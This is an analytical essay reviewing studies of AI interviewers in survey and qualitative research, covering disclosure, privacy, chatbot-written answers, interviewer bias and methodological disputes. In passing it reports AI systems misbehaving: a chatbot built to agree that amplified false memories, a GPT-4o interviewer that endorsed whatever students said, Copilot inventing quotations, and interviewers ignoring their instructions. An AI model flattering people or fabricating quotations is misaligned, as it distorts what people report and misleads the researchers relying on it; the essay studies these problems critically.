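Gratch and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the machine from the effect of being watched. They recruited 239 people through Craigslist for a spoken interview about mental health with an animated woman on a screen. They told some participants that a computer controlled her, and told others that she was controlled by a colleague in another room who would see and hear them. Independently of what participants were told, either software or a hidden human chose her responses.

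Participants who believed that the interviewer was automated reported less fear of being judged. They also scored lower on impression management, an indirect measure based on how strongly people agree with statements that make them look good. Whether a human was actually controlling the interviewer made no difference to either result.

The effects were modest, and most of the analysis used only about 145 of the 239 participants. The researchers had to exclude some because the system failed or the hidden operator learned what those participants had been told, but they also excluded anyone who misidentified who was in control. The paper reports an effect on fear of 0.75 standard deviations, but its averages and standard errors imply only about half that.

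The comparison was also between having a live audience and having none. One participant complained, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there." In most studies with AI interviewers, nobody watches live, but people may know that researchers will read the transcript. The sealed envelopes suggest that being read later matters less than having an immediate audience. But a single answer on a sheet of paper reveals much less than a long conversation about someone's job and family.

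Gratch and colleagues measured fear and impression management with questionnaires after the interview, and acknowledged that they had no objective measure of disclosure. They therefore had not shown that people were "more honest" when they believed no human was observing, as USC Today, a university news site, reported.

*Reporting Mental Health Symptoms* (Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues, 2017) measured disclosure among 29 members of the Colorado National Guard after a year in Afghanistan, though technical failures reduced the sample to 24. The soldiers answered three questions about symptoms of post-traumatic stress on an official form that went into their military records, on an anonymous version of the form, and in conversation with a virtual interviewer. They reported the most symptoms to the virtual interviewer. A larger second study found a similar difference, but it was not statistically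 significant.

The soldiers unsurprisingly admitted less on a form that could affect their careers. More interestingly, they reported more symptoms in the interview than on the anonymous form, which Lucas and colleagues attribute to rapport. But the interview always came after the anonymous form, and its questions were worded slightly differently. A soldier who had read a question about nightmares on the form had more time to remember one before the interview. The increase in reported symptoms could reflect more candor, better recall or a looser idea of what counts as a symptom.

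### Feeling comfortable with a language model

Studies of candor measure three different things: how comfortable people say they felt, how much they disclosed, and whether they told the truth. For example, an AI interviewer might ask an office worker whether he checks the reports that a chatbot writes for him. He may say afterward that he felt comfortable, and he may have disclosed a great deal, including his employer's name and his boss's temper. He may still have lied about checking the reports, which only the edit history of his files could reveal.

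Respondents' comfort is the easiest thing to measure. *AI Telephone Surveying* (Leybzon, Gillen and colleagues, 2025) reports a study by the survey company SSRS and staff of VKL Research, which built the AI interviewer. The AI called 104 members of an American survey panel in March and again in April 2025 and asked questions that touched on personal finances, crime and violence. Several days later, a human called those who had answered at least one question. In both rounds, most people said they were at least as comfortable with the AI as with a human. In the second round, six of the 24 people who completed the follow-up said they were more comfortable with the AI, while nobody in the first round did.

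These numbers are tiny, and they probably exclude many of the people who disliked the idea. Of the 70 people who picked up in the second round, 29 hung up during the introduction, when the AI identified itself. On the other hand, some people in the follow-up may not have wanted to tell a human caller that they preferred a machine.

A few respondents also gave the same answer to a series of questions without listening to them in full. Leybzon and colleagues suspect that people feel freer to do this when no human is there to notice. If so, the lack of judgment that makes it easier to admit something embarrassing may also lead people to put less effort into their answers.

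Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, asked 373 people to imagine a mental health consultation in which the last question was whether they ever saw or heard things that others didn't. Willingness to disclose averaged 4.78 for a doctor in person, 4.23 for a doctor by chat and 3.85 for a chatbot. The researchers conclude that people are less willing to disclose to chatbots than to humans, but the difference between the chatbot and the doctor by chat was not statistically significant.

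That comparison was also weak because many people in the doctor group weren't convinced they were dealing with a doctor. When asked on a scale from 1 to 7 whether they had chatted with a machine, the doctor group averaged 5.12, not far below the chatbot group's 5.92. It is also easier to say what one would tell an imaginary doctor than to tell a real one. The study is better evidence that people want a human for serious medical matters than that they would hide symptoms from a chatbot.

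### How much people disclose

In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) looked at what people wrote. German university students exchanged answers to personal questions, such as what they valued most in a friendship, with a partner whose answers the researchers had prepared in advance. A human had written some sets of answers, and a language model had written the others. The researchers told some students that the partner was human and others that it was an AI, regardless of who had written the answers.

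Among the 334 students in this comparison, those who believed their partner was an AI wrote an average of 182 words, about 8% fewer than the 198 written by those who believed it was human. What they wrote was no less personal, as the share of words about themselves, emotions or relationships was almost the same in both groups, at 34%. This supports the idea that people make a little less effort for a machine. However, the researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance, and the data are from spring 2024. Many students have since become far more used to chatting with AI.

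A word count is also a crude measure of disclosure. "I love my friends and family" would score very high, while "heroin, twice a week" would score close to zero even though it reveals more. In the Copenhagen experiment, only students with the AI interviewer skipped questions, which is another small hint that they may have made less effort or felt freer not to answer.

Students who thought their partner was human also used slightly more personal language when the answers came from the model. The model had invented characters who talked freely about their feelings, and the students apparently responded in kind. An AI interviewer could also invent a personal history, such as a difficult childhood, but it would be deceiving people to get them to confide in it.

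Studies don't always need participants to disclose more. In *Disclose with Care* (Li, Xiao and Li, 2026), a chatbot interviewed 188 Americans about using AI for job interviews, including uses they had hidden. Afterward, one group could edit their transcripts freely, a second could do the same but also got AI suggestions for removing identifying details, such as replacing a school's name with "local school district", and a third couldn't edit anything.

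| | No editing | Free editing | Editing with AI suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 66 | 62 | 60 |
| Identifying details per message in the final transcript | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Average answer quality (0 to 8) | 4.9 | 5.2 | 5.0 |

The suggestions removed 41% of the identifying details in that group, without a significant loss of quality. People who edited freely mostly fixed typos or added information, which slightly increased the number of identifying details. Comfort was about the same in all three groups, even though some groups left in more identifying details than others.

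Li and colleagues see this as confirmation that people overshare with chatbots. The experiment does show that many people will remove details once someone points them out. But it can't show that the chatbot caused the oversharing, because there was no human interviewer for comparison and the chatbot itself asked about education and jobs. Editing also gave limited protection, because the researchers asked everyone in the two editing groups for permission to keep the original transcript as well. All 122 agreed, although they could have refused without losing any pay.

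None of these experiments with language models checked answers against records, so they provide no direct evidence of whether people answered truthfully. Researchers could repeat the study of graduates with an AI interviewer as a fourth option. For research on AI, they could ask people how often they had used a chatbot for a given task that month and, with permission, check the same people's logs. This would avoid the mismatch in Anthropic's comparison of self-reports with usage. Researchers can't check values themselves against records, but they can check some of the claims about behavior that people usually make to support their values.

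### When a company's AI asks about its own products

A nonjudgmental interviewer is less useful when Claude asks people about Claude. It may help someone admit that a chatbot wrote their wedding speech, but it doesn't help someone who feels awkward about criticizing a product to its maker. Kleinert and colleagues mention an older theory that people unthinkingly apply social habits, such as politeness, to machines. If that is right, some users will soften their complaints about Claude when Claude is asking.

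Other participants have a reason to exaggerate. For example, a subscriber who wants the AI to refuse fewer requests may benefit from overstating the problem to the company that can fix it. It is therefore hard to predict whether that company's sponsorship makes the results too positive or too negative overall.

Anthropic's participants were willing to criticize AI, since unreliability was their most common concern. Some of the professionals also admitted using AI to hide from colleagues how much effort or attention they were giving. These studies don't show how much more participants would have told someone else. To find out, Anthropic and a university could each interview a random half of the same group of users under its own name, with the same model and interview guide.

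Fear of being identified can also make people less candid. The participants in Anthropic's larger study had accounts with the company, so anyone who had broken its rules for using Claude had a reason not to say so. Li and colleagues warn that the detail that makes these interviews valuable also makes participants easier to identify, and they cite the scientists who were identified from transcripts Anthropic published. Anthropic's reply that the participants had consented is fair, but someone who reads it before the next study would be wise to say less about their work.

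Anthropic's newer terms let it combine a person's answers with summaries of their Claude use. This could help researchers check whether the answers are true, but it also gives careful participants a good reason not to mention anything private.

Other research teams make narrower promises. Li and colleagues gave participants much the same assurances about OpenAI's handling of their answers as Chopra and Haaland had. In *How can LLMs Support Policy Researchers?* (2026), participants in 30-minute chatbot interviews were told to share only what they would be comfortable posting in a public forum. This is an honest way to protect people, but it limits candor. The study compared these interviews with posts on Reddit, where people often use pseudonyms and may well say more.

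It is unclear how closely participants read such notices. In the privacy experiment, people who knew in advance that they could edit their transcripts wrote about as much as those who couldn't. If most people don't think about who will keep the transcript, an AI interviewer may get candid answers for now, but a well-publicized leak could change that quickly.

### Answers that participants didn't write

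All of this assumes that participants write their own answers. On a paid panel, someone can copy a question into a chatbot, paste the reply back and finish sooner. The reply isn't evidence of the person's values, even if it isn't exactly a lie about them. Language models easily produce long, relevant and specific text, so a study that judges depth by these qualities could score the fake answers above the real ones.

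*A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) estimated how common this is by recording copying and pasting. The researchers flagged anyone who either copied text from the survey and pasted text from elsewhere, or pasted at least once for every open question. In an ordinary five-minute survey, they flagged 8% of participants. The study had 150 Prolific participants across three versions of the survey, so if the groups were equal, 8% is four people out of 50. The true rate could then easily be anywhere from about 2% to 19%.

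The method can also wrongly flag someone who writes every answer in another program to check the spelling and then pastes it in. It would miss a cheat who photographs the screen, gets an answer from a chatbot and retypes it, because that triggers neither rule. It would also miss a program that types its answers directly into the form.

In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of the 100 researchers who had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers said they had seen answers they believed a language model had written. This figure doesn't measure the share of answers that were fake, since a researcher who found one among thousands counts the same as one who found hundreds. Some of the other 56 may also have missed such answers. Just over half of the 44 removed the answers they suspected, but six (13.6%) sometimes kept them without any special treatment.

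Only five of the 44 used automated detectors, and caution about them is understandable. Suppose 80 of 1,000 participants paste in model-written answers, and a detector catches 80% of these but also wrongly flags 5% of real ones. It would flag 64 fake answers and 46 real ones, so more than 40% of the people a researcher removed would have written their own answers. If the detector mistook careful, formal writing for a model's, removing people who write that way would also bias the results.

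Measures to prevent cheating have drawbacks. Li and colleagues disabled copying and pasting in their interviews, which stops the easiest form of cheating but doesn't stop participants from retyping text. Researchers can tell participants not to use a chatbot, although some of those surveyed worry that a warning gives people the idea. Tirumala and colleagues point out that spoken interviews leave a recording that researchers can check for fraud. But recording a person's voice also makes them easier to recognize and may make them less willing to talk about anything embarrassing.

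The Global Dialogues and Anthropic's interviews with professionals are both exposed to this problem because they relied on paid online participants. In a collective dialogue, a fake answer can also affect the overall results, since participants may vote for a smooth, balanced paragraph even if none of them held that view before a chatbot wrote it.

The surest way to know who wrote an answer is to have people take part on site, using a computer provided by the researchers with no access to other chatbots. The Copenhagen students came to campus but brought their own devices, so they could still have cheated. But on-site interviews give up most of the scale that makes AI interviewers attractive. And if a supervisor walks around the room to make sure people write their own answers, participants may again feel watched.

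## Bias that the interviewer adds

Even when participants write every word themselves, the interviewer can influence what they write. Human interviewers can do this through personal traits such as gender. Guven and colleagues cite a 1985 study by Robert Groves and Nancy Fultz on gender effects among telephone interviewers who asked about the economy. A typed AI interview removes the voice and face, but the interviewer can still lead people toward an answer, praise their opinions, misstate what they said or question some people more closely than others.

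### Leading questions

The wording of a question can change what people report. In a study by Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer, people who had watched a video of a car accident gave different estimates of the speed depending on the verb in the question, such as "hit" or "contacted".

Loftus also worked on *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), in which 200 people watched a silent video of an armed robbery. Three of the four groups then answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of them misleading. One of the five mentioned where the robbers dropped off their car, although they had arrived on foot. The first group answered on a form, the second to a scripted chatbot, and the third to a language-model chatbot instructed to agree with each answer and reinforce it. The table gives the share of the five misleading details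 that people later remembered as real.

| Group | Right away | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questioning | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that agreed | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The misleading questions doubled the rate of false memories even on a form. The difference between the form and the scripted chatbot could be due to chance, but the rate was about 10 percentage points higher with the agreeing chatbot than with the scripted one. Chan and colleagues built the agreeing chatbot to mislead people, so the result shows what a bad interviewer can do rather than how a typical one affects people.

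Researchers normally instruct AI interviewers not to lead respondents, but there is little evidence on how often the AI interviewers do so anyway. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) cites a study by Kaiyrbekov and colleagues in which AI phone agents got more questions answered than web forms did but carried a higher risk of leading questions. In the seminar experiment by Wuttke and colleagues, however, the student interviewers suggested answers more often than the AI did.

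An AI interview can shift people's answers even when its instructions forbid leading questions. In December 2024, Austin, Hohe and colleagues randomly assigned 2,243 people to five versions of a survey about immigration and tariffs (*An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys*, 2025). One question asked whether undocumented immigrants should have a way to stay in the United States legally "if certain requirements are met". People who discussed the issue with an AI before answering were 0.35 points more supportive on a seven-point scale than the other groups (interval 0.13 to 0.57). The researchers found no such effect for tariffs.

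People's views may have shifted because the AI nudged them, or because they had time to think. Someone who works out which requirements they would want, such as a clean criminal record, may find the policy easier to accept. Before answering, this group also read a sentence telling them that they had "thought it through". The experiment had no human interviewers, so it can't show whether one would have had the same effect.

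Another group answered first, discussed their answer with the AI, and answered the same question again later in the survey. They were 13 percentage points more likely to change their immigration answer than people who got no follow-up, and 8 points more likely to change their tariff answer. A fixed question, "Why do you hold this position on this issue?", raised the rate by 6 points for immigration and 3 points for tariffs, though the tariff increase could be due to chance. Having to give reasons therefore seems to account for part of the change. The AI's follow-ups also made opinions more extreme, but only by about 0.05 points.

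Austin and colleagues point out that it is unclear which answer is the "true" attitude. For a study of considered values, the answer after the discussion may be the better one. But that answer is a poor basis for claims about what the public thinks, since most people haven't had the discussion.

### Praise and agreement

*When the Interviewer Is a Bot* audits 15 spoken interviews in which a 2025 version of GPT-4o asked university students about AI. The interviewer only acknowledged the answer in 27% of its 428 turns, and asked for an example or more detail in about 5%.

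The audit distinguishes praise for a person's effort from endorsement of their opinion. One student described how companies might use AI to produce data and train new employees. The interviewer called these "great examples", which is harmless encouragement, but added that AI "could definitely speed up learning processes". It then asked about downsides, and when the student described some, it replied, "you're right".

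The interviewer had endorsed both sides, which looks more like a habit of agreeing than a fixed opinion about AI. That habit could still bias an interview by giving people little reason to reconsider their first answers. One participant said the interviewer had "spun its own, I guess, bias". But the audit was small, the researchers had built the interviewer themselves, and they had no human-led interviews on the same topic for comparison.

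The AI in the seminar experiment also paid compliments. No study of values seems to have randomly varied whether the interviewer gives praise, so nobody knows how much praise changes the answers. This would be easy to test with an AI interviewer, since the experiment needs only two sets of instructions and a check that the interviewer followed them.

### Other people's words

Good interviewers restate an answer to check that they understood it. Students in the audit liked this and took it as a sign of listening. But a paraphrase can replace someone's idea with a neater one, as when Claude turned a list of chores into a wish for "mental bandwidth".

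People don't often object to how a chatbot categorizes their answers. Barari and colleagues found that participants accepted nearly every category it proposed. The totals are more reassuring, because each category's popularity after confirmation correlated strongly with its popularity in the other groups, at 0.75 to 0.88. Even with a high correlation, one category could still be several points too large. Human interviewers also make mistakes when they have to categorize answers on the spot, and Barari and colleagues cite research on their mishearing and mistyping.

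An older experiment shows that a writing assistant's suggestions can shift its users' opinions. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some of them had an assistant, based on GPT-3, that suggested sentences in favor of social media. Afterward, 45% of this group said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of people who wrote without help.

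The assistant was designed to be one-sided and wrote parts of people's posts, so an interviewer's occasional paraphrase probably has a much smaller effect. The more relevant finding is that few people noticed the bias. Only 10% of participants whose opinion matched the assistant's suggestions found them unbalanced, compared with 30% of those whose opinion the suggestions contradicted. Participants' ratings are therefore weak evidence that an interviewer was neutral.

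### Unequal follow-up questions

An interviewer could word every question neutrally and still bias a study by asking more follow-up questions about some opinions than others. Suppose it asks everyone who fears losing their job for an example, but moves on when someone says that AI is fine. The transcripts will contain more detail about the fears than about the approval, and an analyst may conclude that the fears are stronger.

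There seems to be no published test of whether AI interviewers ask more follow-up questions when answers take one side of an issue. Researchers could test this without real participants by writing pairs of answers that are equally long and vague but take opposite sides, giving them to the interviewer and counting its follow-ups. They could also use Anthropic's 1,250 public transcripts, but the check would be rougher because critics and enthusiasts may differ in how clearly they write, which could also affect the number of follow-ups.

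Human interviewers may favor people they have something in common with. One student in the audit thought AI could reduce this bias, which is a reasonable hope, but the audit didn't test whether it does.

### Languages and cultures

Another student in the audit, who spoke English as a second language, found the AI easier to talk to than people, who can show confusion or impatience when a speaker struggles. An interviewer that reacts the same way to every accent would be an advantage.

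Language models work better in some languages than in others. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) found that several models gave consistently worse answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew than in English, Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese. Because another model graded the answers, the researchers checked the grading by translating some answers between English and Hindi. Those first written in Hindi still scored lower. Jakesch and colleagues also cite small audits in which the values in GPT-3's output were closer to dominant American values than to those of other cultures.

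These studies tested how models answer questions rather than how they ask them. No study seems to have run the same AI interview in several languages and compared the follow-up questions. Such a comparison would help interpret Anthropic's study in 70 languages, in which more participants in Sub-Saharan Africa than in North America raised no concerns about AI. Weaker probing in some languages could explain part of that difference, but it may explain none of it, since many of the interviews in Sub-Saharan Africa could have been in English or French.

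Researchers could learn more by randomly assigning bilingual participants to be interviewed in one of their languages. They would need to compare the interviewer's questions as well as the answers, because people may express themselves differently in each language even if the interviewer adds no bias.

### Hundreds of interviewers or one

Replacing a team of human interviewers with one model also changes the statistics. Suppose each human interviewer pushes answers slightly in their own direction. Two people who had the same interviewer will then give slightly more similar answers than two who didn't. If *ρ* is the correlation this creates and each interviewer questions *m* people, the variance of the study's average grows by a factor of about

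1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

The factor comes from the variance of the sum of one interviewer's *m* answers. If the answers are independent and each has variance σ², the sum has variance *m*σ². Correlation adds *ρ*σ² for each of the *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs of answers, and dividing the resulting variance by *m*σ² gives the formula. With 100 interviews per interviewer and a correlation of only 0.01, the factor is 1.99, so 10,000 interviews are about as informative as 5,000 independent ones.

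Human teams have this drawback too, but the interviewers' individual biases partly cancel out. If researchers assign participants to interviewers at random, they can also compare interviewers and estimate how large the biases are.

Suppose 80,508 people answer a question and opinion is split 50–50. The standard error from sampling is about 0.18 percentage points. With 805 human interviewers and a correlation of 0.01 between answers given to the same interviewer, it rises to about 0.25. The same correlation implies that an interviewer typically shifts the result by 5 points, up or down. If one interviewer, picked at random, did all the interviews, a typical error of 5 points would remain however many people took part.

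An AI interviewer's bias could be smaller or larger than a typical person's. If 50% of people hold a view and the AI shifts the result by 3 points, a study of about 100,000 interviews will report about 53%, with a 95% confidence interval from 52.7% to 53.3%. That interval is narrow but excludes the true figure. An unbiased random sample of about 280 people would be just as accurate on average. More interviews with the same model would neither reduce the shift nor reveal it.

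Teams of human interviewers can introduce a constant shift too. If people exaggerate their good behavior to any human listener, hiring more interviewers won't remove it. A constant shift does less harm to comparisons, because it cancels out when it affects both groups equally. An AI interviewer that makes everyone's answers 3 points more positive would still measure the difference between teachers and nurses correctly. But it would distort comparisons between countries if its bias varied with the language.

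### Looking for the shift

Researchers could test for interviewer bias by randomly assigning participants to different models. If two models get different results, at least one of them is shifting the answers. An 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference would require about 4,400 interviews with each model, which is practical only in very large studies. Agreement between models would be less informative, because models trained on similar text may share a bias.

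When Wuttke and colleagues tried GPT-5 with instructions they had tested on GPT-4o, it lost focus and asked far too many follow-up questions, so they kept GPT-4o. A difference between models may therefore arise only because the instructions suit one of them better.

Randomly varying the interview within one model costs less than using several models. Tirumala and colleagues report that AI voice interviewers can shuffle the order of questions and answer options. Researchers could also vary the wording of a follow-up, or whether the interviewer may offer a summary. Austin and colleagues found the shift on immigration only because they randomized the order of the interview and the closed question. Such experiments measure the effect of a particular choice, but they can't detect a bias present in every version.

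Human interviewers could provide an outside comparison if they questioned a random part of the sample. A few hundred interviews would reveal a large gap between their results and the AI's, and might show where the AI misses things. Detecting a 3-point gap would take about 2,200 independent interviews, or 4,300 if each interviewer did 100 and answers given to the same interviewer had a correlation of 0.01. At $120 an interview, the rough cost that Chopra and Haaland's figures imply, 4,300 interviews would cost more than half a million dollars. Even then, a gap would not show whether the AI or the human interviewers were right.

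Publishing the instructions helps other researchers repeat a study, but it doesn't show whether the interviewer followed them. The interviewer in the audit had instructions to ask one question at a time, yet 29% of its turns that included a question included more than one, and participants often answered only the first. Austin and colleagues acknowledge that their AI sometimes exceeded its limit of three follow-ups.

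Transcripts are much better evidence of the interviewer's conduct, but they can expose participants. Guven and colleagues publish their instructions, interview guide and scores, but withhold the transcripts because they promised confidentiality. Researchers who have made that promise could still have people code the interviewer's turns and publish how often it praised, led and probed participants, broken down by participants' language and opinion.

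## Objections from qualitative researchers

Counting how often an AI interviewer praised or led people makes sense if its influence is an error to measure and reduce. Many qualitative researchers think instead that an interviewer's own life and opinions help the interviewer understand other people, so an interviewer without any lacks something useful. Comparing transcripts can't settle this disagreement, because it is about what an interview is for.

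### What counts as a qualitative study

In *Qualitative Researchers Point Out The Limitations of AI's Contributions* (May 2026), Cotter, De and Kumar, who study digital technology through interviews, challenge Anthropic's claim to have run the largest qualitative study ever. They accept that an AI interviewer can collect qualitative data, meaning text, audio and anything else that isn't a number. But they argue that qualitative inquiry, which explores how people make sense of their experiences, takes capacities that an AI model lacks.

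Anthropic's claim is plausible if it refers to the data collected, but doubtful if it refers to the kind of inquiry. The study's main results are percentages and comparisons between regions, which surveys are designed to produce. Researchers who want to know how people make sense of AI more often talk to a few dozen people at length. Anthropic could have avoided the dispute, without changing its findings, by claiming instead to have conducted the largest number of research interviews.

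Cotter and colleagues object to equating AI-conducted interviews with what human interviewers do, not to collecting data this way. In a comment under their article, a reader asked what researchers should do when a study requires thousands of interviews in many languages. That is a good argument for using an AI interviewer instead of a questionnaire, but it doesn't address their objection. The reader also assumes that the study needed 80,508 people, which is true only if the aim was to count and compare them.

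### Interviews as joint work

Cotter and colleagues suggest that someone who grew up poor may feel more comfortable discussing debt and public assistance with an interviewer from a similar background. What the person says then depends on who is asking, so the two produce the account together. An AI interviewer has no personal background, so if this is right, its interviews are a different kind of conversation rather than a cheaper version of a human interview.

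Survey researchers also accept the premise, although they call it an interviewer effect and try to reduce it. But the example about debt favors interviewers who resemble the participant, not humans in general, and a well-paid professor might do worse than a machine. Cotter and colleagues anticipate this objection and argue that any human shares something with a participant, if only the experience of having thoughts and emotions. That may be true, but the disclosure studies found that a human listener can also make people hold back.

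The argument does justify more modest claims. People in Anthropic's study answered Claude's questions and might have told a colleague or a union representative something else. "What 81,000 people told Claude they want" would be a more accurate title than *What 81,000 people want from AI*.

Cotter and colleagues also object that Anthropic Interviewer works from fixed instructions and so only carries out tasks, whereas a human interviewer responds to a person's words, tone and manner. One reply is that large projects already send out assistants with brief training and a script, as Guven and colleagues point out. If their interviews count as qualitative research, following a script can't be what disqualifies a machine. This reply doesn't answer the objection about shared experience, because even an inexperienced assistant has a life to draw on. The assistant can also tell the team if people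 went quiet when a topic such as rent came up.

### A researcher who can examine their own standpoint

Positionality is how a researcher's background and beliefs place them in relation to the people they study, and reflexivity is the practice of examining how this affects the research. For example, Cotter and colleagues, who teach at universities and interview students, consider what students might not tell a professor. They argue that Claude can't practice reflexivity because it has no life history and can't reflect on itself. They add that a model with no standpoint still isn't neutral, since it can reproduce the dominant views in its training data and those of the company that built it.

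The widely discussed statement *We Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Reflexive Qualitative Research* (Jowsey, Braun and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about analysis, on behalf of 419 qualitative researchers from 32 countries. Two of them, Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke, developed reflexive thematic analysis, in which the researcher's own perspective helps shape the themes found in the data. The statement argues that such methods need "a subjective, positioned, and reflexive researcher" and rejects generative AI in every phase, including the first round of coding.

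Jowsey et al. (2025) also object on ethical grounds, citing the harm that AI does to the environment and to the workers who filter out toxic content. Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Jowsey et al. (2025)*, quotes their view that this objection and the methodological ones are "interconnected". Evidence about the quality of interviews could not answer the ethical objection. Guven and colleagues list lower environmental impact as one advantage of small local models, but that does little for the workers.

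The statement's arguments are mainly about analysis, so they apply more directly to Claude's sorting of transcripts than to its interviewing. The statement's title also limits it to reflexive research, and Anthropic never claimed that its analysis was reflexive. However, De Paoli (2025) points out in *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?* that the statement also says qualitative research in general "should remain a distinctly human practice".

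De Paoli objects that the statement's argument is metaphysical. He compares it to the question "Can machines think?", which Alan Turing replaced in 1950 with a test of how a machine behaves. De Paoli would instead ask whether an AI's analysis comes close enough to a human analyst's. He also reexamined one of five datasets from a related paper by Jowsey and colleagues, a set of interviews about parenting. In that paper, Microsoft's Copilot had invented seven of the eight quotations it gave from the interviews. De Paoli split the work into steps for a different model, GPT-4o, and traced all 21 quotations he sampled to the data, although the model had shortened four.

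This is a good answer to the paper about Copilot, which used a single prompt for the whole analysis, but it doesn't answer the statement. In reflexive analysis, two researchers with different lives may reasonably find different themes in the same interviews, so matching a human analyst isn't the goal. But if no result could count as evidence that a machine's analysis is good enough, people who don't already share the statement's view of meaning have little reason to accept its position.

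Goh (2026), who runs a company that sells AI tools for qualitative research, gives a better reply in *Qualitative researchers' AI rejection is based on identity, not reason*. He describes a study of classroom discussions in which an AI counted a pupil's personal anecdote as evidence for an argument, after the human analysts had dismissed it. The disagreement made the researchers reconsider what they meant by reasoning. An AI can therefore prompt reflexivity without being reflexive itself. Two of Goh's other arguments are weaker. He notes that the AI in the study agreed with human experts 96% of the time, but this fails to answer the objection for the same reason as De Paoli's test. He also claims that the signatories are protecting their identity, which concerns their motives and doesn't address their argument.

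Other replies also leave the reflection to people. Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Positions*, want researchers to use the technology critically and warn that rejecting it entirely could close off new methods. *Why We Should Reject to Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likewise opposes a categorical ban. The remaining disagreement, which is fairly narrow, is about whether a researcher who lets a model do the first coding still knows the material well enough to interpret it.

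That defense depends on a researcher who reads the interviews. Reading Anthropic's 80,508 transcripts at five minutes each would take one person more than three years of full-time work. The company's staff can examine their own choices, as they did with the order of the questions. But for most of the interviews, probably nobody thought about how the particular participant saw the interviewer, during the conversation or afterward.

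Publishing transcripts would let other people do some of the interpretation. A reanalysis of Anthropic's interviews with professionals used different assumptions and reached less flattering conclusions, which shows that a second reading can be worthwhile. Typed interviews suit this well because the transcript contains everything the two sides exchanged. This answers the objection about interpretation only where transcripts are public, and those of the 80,508 users are not. Publication doesn't answer the objection that an interview is the joint work of interviewer and participant, because a new reader can't ask the questions a human interviewer would have asked.

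### Time, trust and context

In *Qualitative Literacy*, Small and Calarco treat exposure (time spent with the people or places under study) as a precondition for good qualitative research. A chat of 10 to 15 minutes, like those in Anthropic's trial, offers very little.

Length is the easiest part of this objection to fix. Park and colleagues' AI interviewer talked to each person for two hours, and a researcher could arrange several sessions. The harder problem is that exposure is supposed to change the researcher. Someone who has done 40 interviews has learned which questions get poor answers and what people mean by a local expression, and can use that knowledge in the next one. An AI interviewer normally starts every interview with the same instructions.

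Researchers could update those instructions themselves. For example, Anthropic could have paused after 500 interviews, had people read them, and added a question about something unexpected. Later answers would then be harder to compare with earlier ones.

More exposure doesn't always help. Anria (2023), in *Qualitative Literacy*, a review that shares the book's title, asks what happens if a researcher spends too long in the wrong place, and warns that someone immersed in detail can miss the general pattern. An interviewer who returns several times may earn trust, but a program that remembers everything from last time might make people more guarded.

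### Why scores persuade only one side

Exposure is one of six standards that Anria takes from the book.

| Standard | What a reader should look for |
|---|---|
| Exposure | Enough time with the people or places studied |
| Cognitive empathy | An understanding of how participants see the world and themselves |
| Heterogeneity | Differing and even contradictory views and experiences |
| Palpability | Concrete, detailed evidence |
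| Follow-up | A willingness to change direction after a surprise |
| Self-awareness | Attention to how the researcher's presence affects what people say |

Guven and colleagues drew on these standards for their experiment. They used character counts as a proxy for exposure, and their specificity scores come close to measuring palpability, but neither measures whether a researcher understood the participants or changed direction after a surprise. A much larger experiment with the same measures would still leave most of the standards untested.

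Researchers also disagree about the standards themselves. Guven and colleagues cite "Deceptively Approachable", a 2023 critique by the sociologist Iddo Tavory, as a sign of how hard it is to agree on any. Anria objects that a study could do well on all six standards and still teach readers nothing new, because its value also depends on whether its explanation is better than rival ones. In the same symposium, Hilde van Meegdenburg finds the standards useful but worries that they are too abstract for readers without training, who may not recognize cognitive empathy in a text. Jerolmack (2023) raises the question of access to the data in *What Good is Qualitative Literacy Without Data Transparency?* Small and Calarco think that access does little to help readers tell good work from bad.

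Some qualitative researchers would reject the scores even if everyone accepted the scoring standards. A nurse who tells an interviewer "I check everything now" would score low for specificity, because the answer is vague on its own. But if she had described a chatbot's mistake about a dose ten minutes earlier, "now" might be the most revealing word in the interview. Guven and colleagues concede that scoring answers one at a time ignores this kind of context. A survey researcher would treat the omission as measurement error, made tolerable by averaging over many answers, while an interpretive researcher would say the score leaves out what they wanted to study.

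An experiment on cognitive empathy could test whether interviewers understand participants better than people who only read the transcript. A human interviewer and a colleague who had only read the transcript could each write a page on how the participant sees an issue. The participant would then choose the more accurate page without knowing who wrote which. If participants usually chose the interviewer's page, taking part in the conversation would seem to give interviewers an understanding that the transcript doesn't contain. If they didn't, it would be harder to argue that a machine's transcripts are useless for understanding people.

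### AI as the interviewer's assistant

A middle course is to keep the human interviewer and have an AI suggest follow-up questions. Liu, Dai and McGrenere (2026), in *The Interviewer's Perspective*, tested this with 18 people who had one to ten years of interviewing experience. Each held three short video interviews, about time management, team projects and relationships with supervisors. The first interview used no AI. In the other two, a panel beside the video showed either keywords on request or complete questions automatically.

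| Average per interview | No AI | Keywords on request | Automatic questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up questions | 5.8 | 9.8 | 8.7 |
| Follow-ups that used the AI's suggestions | n/a | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Interviewer's own follow-ups | 5.8 | 6.4 | 5.7 |
| Length in minutes | 10.1 | 13.8 | 12.7 |
| Interviewer's rating of quality (1 to 7) | 5.6 | 6.0 | 5.9 |

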